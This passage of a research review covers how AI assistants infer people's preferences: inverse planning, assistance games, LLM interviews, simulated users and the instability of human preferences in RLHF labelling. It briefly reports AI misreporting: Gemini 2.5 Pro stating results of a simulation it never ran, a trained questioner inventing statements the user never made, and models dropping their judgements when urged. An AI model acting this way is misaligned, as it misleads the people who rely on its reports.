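| System | Beliefs | Desires |
|---|---|---|
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI's o3, answering directly | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| LIRAS without the inference program | 0.03 | 0.19 |

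In the last row, the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the same kind of scene description but then had to draw the conclusions itself. It was evidently much better at describing the scene than at reasoning about it. The scores measure agreement with other observers, not accuracy, because an animated student has no real beliefs to check.

In a second set of scenes, a player collects keys to reach one of several gems. The larger o3 model, from 2025, roughly matched LIRAS in most of these scenes, but it did worse when the researchers changed a rule so that one key could open every door of its colour. In one maze, viewers had favoured one gem as the player's goal, but after the rule change they considered two gems about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment, while o3 settled on a single gem. But LIRAS works only on grids, and the description must include rules that people take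 for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building.

Planning separately for every hypothesis also takes too long when someone is already laying the table. Zhang and colleagues move this work into training. A small language model that can process images sees part of a sequence of actions, proposes several hypotheses about the person's beliefs and goals, and gives each one a probability q. Its reward is

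the sum over hypotheses of q × [log(P(actions | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)) − log q]

For a given set of hypotheses, this is highest when the probabilities match the ones from Bayes' rule. With the two possible travellers above, the best answer would be 0.89 and 0.11. Nobody has to label the training data with what people were really thinking, which would be expensive and often impossible. The trained model produces its hypotheses in one pass, and Zhang and colleagues report that it was faster and more accurate than methods that plan on the spot, and that it helped people effectively in real time. However, during training, a planner or another language model has to estimate how probable the actions are under each hypothesis, so the trained model may pick up that estimator's errors about people.

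Language models also do better at written puzzles about other minds when they are made to track what each character knows. In a typical puzzle, someone looks for an object where they left it because they did not see another person move it. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) tested a procedure that updates a character's beliefs only with what that character could see or hear. The procedure raised GPT-5.4's average accuracy on five sets of puzzles from 72.6% to 95.6%.

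A version with fixed rules and no language model averaged 75.6%. It solved every puzzle in one set but only 7% in another. The researchers had refined the rules on the test puzzles, though without using the answers. Qian and colleagues conclude that some of the puzzle sets may overstate how well language models understand other minds.

### Assistance games

The inference methods described so far treat people as if they were acting alone. But a traveller who knows that the assistant learns from their bookings has a reason to choose flights partly to influence what it learns. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a person making coffee while a robot watches. The quickest way to make a cup is a poor way to teach the robot, because a good teacher would also explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. They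 add that the robot should aim for the person to get what they want, rather than learn to want coffee for itself.

They therefore describe a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows, though both know the initial probability of each value. The robot observes what the person does, updates its probabilities for θ, and acts to earn the highest expected reward. Nobody has to tell the person to teach or the robot to learn, because both benefit when the robot learns θ.

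In their main example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1. But if the robot sees two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, which loses 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 later.

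Making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ), making two paperclips to 92 × θ, and making one of each to 51. Someone who thinks ahead will therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that assumed the person was working alone would therefore conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, which is too precise, although here it would still make the right items.

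A robot that makes this assumption can also fail outright. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The next block can go on top or at the side if the person wants an L, but it has to go at the side if they want the other shape.

Let b be the probability that the robot initially gives to the other shape. Suppose it assumes that the person never makes a wrong move and is equally likely to make either of two good ones. When the person places a block at the side, the probability of the other shape rises to

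b / [b + (1 − b) × ½] = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the result is one third, so the robot still expects an L and completes it. If the person had placed the block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that they wanted an L, so no move can get them the other shape. This happens whenever b starts below one third, however rational the robot thinks the person is.

The problem disappears if the robot assumes that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted an L could have made that obvious by building upwards, so a block at the side signals the other shape. Some researchers object that this interpretation depends heavily on whether the person is trying to communicate. Someone who wanted an L might place a block at the side without meaning it as a signal, and the robot would then build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds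 more to what people do, so people have more control over the result even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

Finding good strategies for both the person and the assistant is computationally hard. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) designed efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who play many rounds. In the long run, the two earn on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Their guarantee holds only if the person follows an algorithm too, which few people would do.

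Results on a particular task can be encouraging even without such guarantees. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Previous assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, but this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰, because a goal specifies every block in the house. Only the player sees the house's blueprint. The assistant's neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. In training, a search procedure uses these predictions to find helpful actions, and the network learns to choose them.

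The assistant needed a simulated player to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried players that acted almost optimally, including one that approximated the noisy choice model, but these predicted real people's actions badly. The simulated players finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. The researchers settled on a player that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 games. This result is a reason for caution about the other methods here, most of which assume that people plan well apart from random errors.

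With this simulated player, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the player's own building actions from 245 to 179. A second assistant, which had learned by imitating an expert human helper, built only 3%. Real players rated the helpfulness of the first assistant at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator at 1.7 and an expert human helper at 4.0. They were impressed by how the first assistant learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and a player removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks. But these players knew exactly what they wanted because they were copying a blueprint, and someone booking a trip may not.

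An assistant may also be able to help without working out what the person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes only the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. A travel assistant built on this principle would fill in the traveller's passport number and let them choose the flight.

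## Language models that interview the user

Most of the methods so far need a designer to decide in advance what might matter. The booking test describes a flight by four numbers, so an assistant that relies on it cannot learn that the traveller avoids changing planes in Denver. A language model has been trained on a great deal of writing by travellers about flights, and it can ask about anything in ordinary words. Some researchers argue that this general knowledge lets free conversation replace the designed questionnaire. Others think that a language model also needs an explicit probability model to track what the answers have revealed and which questions are still worth asking.

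### Replacing the questionnaire with a conversation

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) named the conversational approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They instructed GPT-4 to question a person for five minutes. Then they gave it the transcript and a new case, and asked it to estimate how likely that person was to say yes. The transcript is the system's only record of what the person wants, as the system has no utility function.

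The researchers tried three types of question. GPT-4 could make up an example for the person to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health. It could ask a yes/no question, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health. Or it could ask an open question, such as what hobbies they have and why they like them.

The study had 388 real participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic. The topics were which online articles the person would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead, and some in the article task rated existing articles. The researchers scored each method by the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's real answers. If GPT-4 assigned "yes" a probability of 80% and the person said no, the score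 for that case was 0.2.

Interviews beat the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the score also included speed of learning. Yes/no questions beat the paragraph in all three subjects, although the groups were too small to confirm the result for the moral subject. In the article task, interviews also did significantly better than having people rate existing articles, especially when the questions were open. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

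In the email task, one participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. As with example critiquing, people seem to notice some of their preferences only when they see a case that tests them, so a paragraph written beforehand can leave those preferences out. On average, GPT-4's predictions in this task were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information at all, though the difference may be noise.

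The gains were modest, partly because GPT-4 could predict many answers without knowing anything about the individual. On average, the answers to a test question were about as uncertain as a 78% to 22% split. Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed what people wanted. The share of people who said yes to each test question was similar after an interview and after writing a paragraph. This comparison would reveal a shift in the whole group, but not opposite shifts that cancel out.

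Finally, they tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for the participants when given a short description of an imaginary person. It imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral questions. Most later studies have used such stand-ins anyway, because they are cheap and their "true" preferences are already recorded.

### Training a model to ask

Li and colleagues relied on instructions alone. Andukuri and colleagues trained a model to ask, using a method they called *STaR-GATE* (2024), in which language models play three parts. An "oracle" sees both a task and a description of an imaginary user, and writes the ideal response. A role-player answers questions as that user. The questioner sees only the task and has to find out the rest. The training procedure scores each conversation by

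log P(ideal response | task, conversation)

which is how probable the ideal response becomes for an untrained model that has read the conversation. Suppose the task is to recommend a hotel and the imaginary user has a wheelchair. The ideal response mentions step-free access, and it becomes much more probable if the questioner has asked about mobility. The questioner then trains on the highest-scoring conversations, and the cycle repeats.

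Dou and Liu (2025) argue in *TO-GATE* that a questioner trained only on good conversations never learns what to avoid, so it keeps asking irrelevant questions. Their method generates ten conversations for each task and user, picks the best and the worst, and trains the questioner to make the best more likely relative to the worst. To help the model make better use of the user's answers, it trains the final response in the same way, but with a separate weight. They report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods, with GPT-4 as the judge and scores averaged over both orders of presentation.

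No real person took part in this training. A language model generated the ideal response by predicting what a described person would want, so the questioner learns to uncover whatever another language model would treat as relevant. It gets no practice uncovering preferences missing from the descriptions, such as wanting to avoid a cousin in Denver.

### Adding an explicit probability model

A language model that interviews a user without outside guidance can get stuck on one topic. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin et al., 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 was asking a simulated user what they liked. After one positive answer, it asked for more about the same thing, and then it asked the identical question again. The paper's system instead keeps probabilities for how much the user would like each item and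 uses them to guide the conversation.

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), a language model lists the features that might matter, a statistical procedure picks the most informative question about them, and the language model puts that question into ordinary words. In studies with real users, this combination did better than earlier methods that used only a language model or only a statistical procedure.

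A list of features still limits what the system can learn. *BED-LLM* instead represents each hypothesis about the user as text, such as a paragraph about their taste in films. Each turn has five steps.

1. The language model writes a varied set of hypotheses. It then checks each one against every earlier answer and discards those that don't fit. The survivors all get the same probability.
2. It proposes several multiple-choice questions.
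3. For each question and each hypothesis, it estimates how likely a person of that description would be to give each answer. A short program uses these estimates to calculate the question's information gain.
4. The system asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It records the answer and starts again.

The calculation in the third step is

information gain = (uncertainty about the answer now) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the hypothesis were known)

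Suppose the assistant has four equally likely descriptions of our traveller. Under two of them, there is a 90% chance that the traveller would pay $200 to avoid changing planes, and under the other two, a 10% chance. The overall chance is 50%, so the assistant has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. Knowing which description was right would reduce this to 0.47 bits, so the question provides an expected 0.53 bits of information about which one is right. Now suppose that under all four descriptions, the traveller is equally likely to prefer an aisle or a window seat. The assistant again has one bit of uncertainty, but knowing the right description wouldn't reduce it, so the question provides no information about which one is right. Several earlier methods left out the second term, the uncertainty that remains once the description is known, and would rate the two questions equally.

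The researchers tested the method mainly on the game of 20 Questions, in which the player has to identify a secret animal, celebrity or object. Across six language models, it raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points compared with simply telling the model to ask good questions. They also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the results for GPT-4o on 100 animals:

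| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o asks whatever it likes | 45% |
| GPT-4o reasons in writing before each question | 62% |
| Full method | 93% |
| Without checking hypotheses against earlier answers | 25% |
| GPT-4o picks from the proposed questions by judgement | 70% |
| Without the second term of the formula | 88% |
| GPT-4o estimates hypotheses from answers instead of answers from hypotheses | 70% |

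The check against earlier answers mattered most. GPT-4o often suggested animals that earlier answers had ruled out, and became too confident too early. The last row concerns whether to start from how each kind of person would answer or from what each answer implies about the person. Under Bayes' rule, both lead to the same conclusion. But a language model's two sets of estimates don't agree, and its uncertainty about a short answer is more trustworthy than its uncertainty about a whole description.

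A second test involved tastes in film, which are harder to identify than an animal. The system asked 200 simulated users five questions each and then recommended ten films. The language model that played the user also rated the recommendations. The full method earned higher ratings than simple prompting, but the improvement was smaller than in the game. It was clearest when the questioner and the user came from different model families, which is encouraging because a real user will also differ from the questioner.

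### Learning from other people's preferences

First guesses about a new user can come from a language model's general knowledge or from other users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that bases its guesses on other users. It is meant for cases where an assistant can answer a question correctly but has no information about how the person wants the answer presented. For example, when asked how to treat back pain, the assistant should give a physiotherapist clinical detail and a patient plain advice.

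CAPE first learns which preferences occur together from the complete preference profiles of many users. With a new user, it asks the question with the highest information gain, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeats this up to five times. It then predicts the user's whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and passes the profile to a language model, which writes the response.

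A simplified version with two types of traveller shows how it can learn about things it hasn't asked. Say 60% of travellers are savers and 40% want comfort. Among savers, 80% would accept two stops and 90% would travel with hand luggage only. Among the others, the figures are 10% and 20%. If a new traveller says that two stops are fine, the probability that they are a saver rises from 60% to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 92%

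The probability that they would travel with hand luggage only then rises from 62% to about 85%, although nobody has mentioned luggage.

The main alternative was reinforcement learning, which trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to choose questions and rewarded it according to how well the final response suited the user. On the researchers' scale, 0% is a generic response and 100% is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Averaged over medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, the scores were:

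| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| The same language model with instructions only | 25% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68.5% |
| No questions, assuming the average user's preferences | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 80.8% |

CAPE's statistical model has only about 12,000 parameters. Bose and colleagues attribute CAPE's lead over reinforcement learning to the feedback each method gets. A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which question led to it, and the model trained this way settled into a fixed routine, asking every user the same questions on the mathematical problems. When two users answered a question differently, CAPE asked them different next questions in 39% to 62% of cases.

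But assuming that everyone has average preferences also beat reinforcement learning, and CAPE scored only about five points higher than that with its five questions. Most of CAPE's score therefore came from knowing what people usually want. Six random questions did as well as five chosen ones, so choosing the questions well mattered less than knowing how preferences correlate.

Every user in these experiments was simulated, and each gave minimal answers. When the researchers let the simulated users elaborate, the reinforcement-learning questioner started referring to earlier statements the user had never made, and the simulated user accepted them. A real person would probably have objected. The profiles CAPE learned from came from the same simulated benchmark, so the preferences in them may follow more regular patterns than real people's do. CAPE also brings back much of what free conversation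 was supposed to replace, because somebody has to list the possible preferences for each kind of task, and CAPE can only ask about those.

### How well language models learn from answers

Both sides of this argument depend on how well a language model can revise its view of a person. In the booking test described earlier, language models without special training fell far short of an assistant that applied Bayes' rule exactly. Qiu and colleagues found that most of the models stopped improving after the first round. Running the test for thirty rounds didn't help, and neither did telling the models to reason step by step.

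Part of the trouble was that the models didn't fully use what they had learned. Qiu and colleagues asked them to rate how much the traveller cared about each feature, such as price, on a scale of one to five, and a simple program then used the ratings to choose a flight. The program's choices were generally better than the models' own recommendations.

Those travellers were simulated and never made a mistake. The researchers also recruited 500 real people, who first stated their preferences and then chose among three flights in each of five sets. The untrained models did well from the start, because most people want similar things, such as low fares, but they learned nothing more about the individual. The models trained on the exact assistant's guesses improved from round to round and outperformed the exact assistant itself. Real people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences,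 and the exact assistant treated every choice as error-free, so one mistaken choice could make it rule out the person's true preferences.

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked more closely at what this training achieves, again with simulated travellers. A model trained on the exact assistant's guesses matched that assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the true answers. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the exact assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice, while the other model gave them 48% and 26%.

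The researchers then copied the first model's internal estimates of the traveller's preferences into the second model. The second model's recommendations improved but were still worse than the first's. Evidently, the second model had both estimated the preferences less accurately and been worse at using estimates to make a choice.

In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a model to imitate both the questions and the conclusions of a Bayesian program. In one task, the model asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 others. Before training, its recommendation was on average halfway down the user's ranking, no better than a random pick. After training, it was about a tenth of the way down. To recommend well, the model had to write out its estimates of the user's tastes. A version that imitated only the questions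 and the final choice collected plenty of information but couldn't use it to make a good recommendation.

The skill did not carry over to a different kind of task, such as working out the wiring of a hidden circuit. Qiu and colleagues found better transfer from flights to hotels and online shopping, but in those tasks the model was still inferring someone's taste from their choices. One model's accuracy on hotels rose from 37% to 66% after training only on flights.

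Newer models that reason at length before answering need less help. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested several on 20 Questions and on a task with invented types of protein that gives the model all the probabilities it needs. In one case, the correct probabilities after a measurement were 97% for one type and 3% for another. Gemma 4 answered 64% and 36% with reasoning turned off, but gave the exact answer with it turned on.

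Some of the protein problems have no exact formula and require a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it reported results from a simulation it had not run. It gave 85% to a type whose probability was 26%. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and answered 27%.

Filbry and colleagues also compared BED-LLM with a single prompt that told a reasoning model to list possible animals, propose questions and estimate each question's information gain in its reasoning. With three current open models, the prompt did as well as the full method and at times better. The case for adding external procedures to a language model is therefore weaker than it was in 2025.

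The same models still often contradicted themselves from one conversation to the next. Gemini put the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election at 50% in one chat and the chance of anyone else winning at 55% in another. Such contradictions were much rarer within a single chat. An assistant that helps the same traveller over many months would need to keep a written record of its estimates across conversations.

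These two tasks also did not involve preferences. The protein task supplied the probability of every result, and whether an animal can swim is a matter of fact. But nobody can look up how likely a thrifty traveller is to say "money isn't everything". Better reasoning removes calculation errors, but the assistant still needs evidence from real people to know how what they say relates to what they want.

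### Interviews that predict a person's answers

The largest effort to collect such evidence had a different purpose, to build models of individual people that could answer in their place. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, as that person would.

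People don't always repeat their own answers, so the participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer 81% of the time. The simulations matched their answers 69% of the time, and the researchers divided one figure by the other:

0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

Simulations given only a few demographic facts about the person scored 0.71 on this measure. The interview therefore added 0.14, and the rest of the score required little knowledge of the individual. Long interviews may not be necessary, because the score was still 0.79 after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

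A model can score above 1, because it can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, at random. Their answers on two occasions will match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time, for a score of 0.9/0.82, or about 1.1. If the participants' inconsistency was partly of this kind, the simulations' score of 0.85 was less than 85% of the best possible score.

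Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) reported less favorable results from a broader test in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They built simulations of real people from their answers to about 500 earlier questions, then compared the simulations with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a simulation's answers and the person's own was only about 0.2. The detailed background helped predict how people differed from one another but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

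Predictions can be highly accurate despite a low correlation. If 80% of travellers would choose the cheapest flight, a model that predicts this for everyone is right 80% of the time without identifying any of the other 20%. Peng and colleagues' simulations were based on questionnaires, however, so their results don't show how well two hours of conversation would have predicted the same outcomes.

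## Whether people have stable preferences to report

The Americans whom an AI interviewed for two hours gave the same survey answers two weeks later only 81% of the time. Some may have changed their minds or misread a question. Others may never have had a settled view and worked one out each time they were asked. Psychologists call such an answer a constructed preference, because the person forms it while answering and the question helps to shape it.

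Each further question should improve an assistant's estimate of how much a traveller values an hour saved, provided the traveller has a fixed value. But if the traveller works out a value on the spot, a question about fares and a question about hours may produce different values, and averaging them won't necessarily bring the estimate closer to any value the traveller already held.

### The case for construction

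In "The Construction of Preference" (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form preferences when asked about them. People can face an unlimited number of choices, so they can't have a stored answer to each. Few travellers, for example, have considered whether a 45-minute connection in Oslo is worse than paying another $30. When asked, they have to build an answer from whatever considerations come to mind, and the question influences which ones do.

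John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade, who study consumer decisions, added that people have several ways of building an answer. In the booking example, a traveller who values every hour at $150 will choose the $750 nonstop. The same traveller might instead rule out anything above $400 and take the fastest flight left, the $370 one-stop. Both methods are sensible, and a small change in how a website displays the fares could decide which one the traveller uses.

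Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" describes a range of positions, from the view that people have an answer to any clear question to the view that they have only a few basic values and must derive everything else from them. Fischhoff expected people to have ready answers when a choice is familiar, has few consequences and doesn't put their roles in conflict. For example, someone who flies the same route every week may well know what an hour is worth to them, while someone planning a honeymoon may not.

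Almost everyone accepts that people work out some answers on the spot. They disagree about whether different ways of asking lead to different answers, and whether those answers reflect a settled preference.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, compared two ways of asking about the same bets. This is one of their pairs:

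| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But when students had chosen the safe bet, they asked more for the long shot 83% of the time, and 127 of the 173 students (73%) did so every time. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, occurred in only 6% of cases.

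Carelessness should produce mistakes in both directions. The students weren't indifferent either, since they rated their preference for the safe bet as strong whether or not they later reversed it. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win, here $16, and adjusting it down too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. Reversals were less common when another group named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept.

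Fourteen students then played for real money. They saw each pair three times, with reminders of their earlier choices, and the experimenter urged them to think carefully. They still reversed 56% of their choices of a safe bet, compared with 11% of their choices of a long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with one student who had chosen the safe bet three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. He said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices. If he acted on all of them, he could buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for 400, losing 150 points.

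Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives and loose controls explained the results. Their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), describes experiments they designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted, and they even found more of them when real money was at stake, although economists have since questioned the measure behind that comparison.

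### Changes of wording and swapped choices

Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues showed in 1982 that wording alone can change a choice. They asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that, of every 100 surgery patients, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same facts as numbers of deaths, such as 10 deaths during surgery and none during radiation treatment. Only 18% of those given the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those given the death figures. The effect was about as large among doctors as among patients.

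An assistant faces the same difficulty when it describes a travel connection. "You have a 90% chance of making it" and "you have a 10% chance of missing it" are equally accurate, but a traveller may react to them differently, and no neutral wording would reveal which reaction reflects what they actually want.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, many confidently explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

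A person can like one face slightly more than another and still fail to notice a swap a few seconds later, so missing the swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. It does make people's explanations of their choices less trustworthy. Later work by the same group found that a swap can also change what people want. Participants who accepted a swapped face tended to prefer it in later choices, and reversing people's answers in a political survey shifted their voting intentions.

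### Experience, inherent tastes and noise

Plott later argued that such experiments test people too early. According to his "discovered preference hypothesis", published in 1996, people act on impulse in unfamiliar situations but gradually discover what they want if they get practice, feedback and real stakes. Some evidence supports this. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals survived Grether and Plott's changes of method, but that James Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996. In that experiment, people bid for bets in repeated auctions and saw the results.

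But bidders in an auction can also learn from each other. In 2003, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found evidence that people's bids moved towards the previous round's market price. If so, repetition may have made the bids consistent by giving everyone the same number to start from. The idea that people discover their preferences through practice also offers little help with rare decisions. Someone who flies every week gets plenty of practice at choosing flights, but most people plan honeymoons too rarely to discover a settled preference.

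In "Will I Like a 'Medium' Pillow?" (2008), the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argued that some preferences are inherent, meaning that people have them before they encounter the product. A shopper may pick the medium pillow only because it comes between soft and firm, and would choose differently if the shop stocked different pillows. But whether the pillow suits the shopper's neck doesn't depend on the other pillows, and the shopper may find out after one night's sleep.

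Simonson's argument gives an assistant a better reason to offer samples than to trust questionnaires. If people discover a preference only by trying something, they can't report it beforehand, but they will still construct an answer if asked.

The noisy choice model provides another defence of stable preferences, because it allows a person's choices to vary often while their preference stays the same. Suppose a traveller picks the nonstop flight over the one-stop on 75% of occasions. Under the model, the traveller has a weak preference for the nonstop, with a utility difference of about 1.1 if β is 1. If the choices are independent, the traveller will make the same choice on two occasions only 62.5% of the time.

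To test how far noise in people's choices explains preference reversals, Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, had people choose repeatedly between bets and sums of money. The sum at which someone takes the bet half the time shows what the bet is worth to them. With values inferred this way, the classic reversals largely disappeared, and those that remained were small. When the same people named prices directly, the strong pattern returned.

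Most participants' choices varied from one occasion to the next, but their majority choices were mostly transitive. This is good evidence that people's choices reflect fairly stable but noisy preferences, and that asking them to name a price adds a further distortion. A travel assistant should therefore learn more by offering two flights at stated fares than by asking for the most the traveller would pay. Framing is still a problem, however, because a choice can also depend on how the options are described.

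### Swapped choices in AI training data

Developers who use RLHF rely on annotators, the people who compare or rate a model's responses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators show choice blindness too. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, Wu asked for an explanation but presented the rejected response as the one the person had chosen. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed.

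One participant chose a response that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The response swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet, but the participant praised that response as specific and accurate.

The explanations suggest that people sometimes remembered what they liked. In 34.5% of the swaps, they didn't object but gave reasons that matched their original choice. In 21%, their reasons matched the swapped response, and in 35.5% they wrote something too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting, although Wu checked their classifications by hand.

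The setting made swaps easy to miss. Participants no longer saw the two responses side by side, and the page didn't say whether the response they saw was A or B. The sample was also small, and the 18 objections came from 11 people. Wu's margin of error, 86% to 94%, treats the 200 swaps as independent, so it is probably too narrow.

A bigger limitation is that the swap came after the annotator's original answer was recorded, and an ordinary RLHF project would have used that answer. The 91% therefore doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, or that annotators would choose differently if asked again. Wu leaves repeat testing to future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This might be because their preferences are unstable, or because different people like different responses.

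Wu then tested how wrong labels affect reward models by training them on about 160,000 public comparisons, with some labels reversed at random. Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. Reversing 16% of the labels halved this gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred response higher, changed little. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

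The noisy choice model explains most of this difference. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and someone reverses 30% of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A is now

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

A model trained on these labels should still score A higher, so its accuracy should not change. But the reward gap that fits the labels, ln(p / (1 − p)), falls from 1.39 to 0.49, which a developer who checks only accuracy would miss.

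A smaller gap does no harm by itself, because shrinking every gap by the same proportion would leave the ranking of responses unchanged. Wu therefore had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and used a model trained on the original labels to judge the picks. As more labels were reversed, the benefit of picking shrank, and it disappeared at 50%, although the damaged models' own scores kept rising. The decline before 50% is better evidence of harm than the result at 50%, which was inevitable because reversing half the labels at random leaves no information in them.

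Which labels are wrong also matters. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps changed the small model's preferred response in 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random. If people's preferences are least stable when two responses are close, errors will be concentrated in those pairs. However, Wu didn't measure how often real annotators mislabel pairs, so the study doesn't show that they make this many errors.

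Replacing the annotators with language models brought other problems. Wu tested fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Nine nearly always objected when told they had chosen the other response. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time when its earlier answer contained no reasoning, compared with 1.5% when it did. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the typical model abandoned its choice 91% of the time.

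### Four kinds of answer

Repeating a question is a more direct test of stability than swapping the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same thing twice, or nearly so. They divide annotators' answers into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | Leave it out or count it for less |
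| Constructed preference | A judgement based on whatever stood out at the time | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misread response or a misunderstood scale | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not fully formed | Use it for training |

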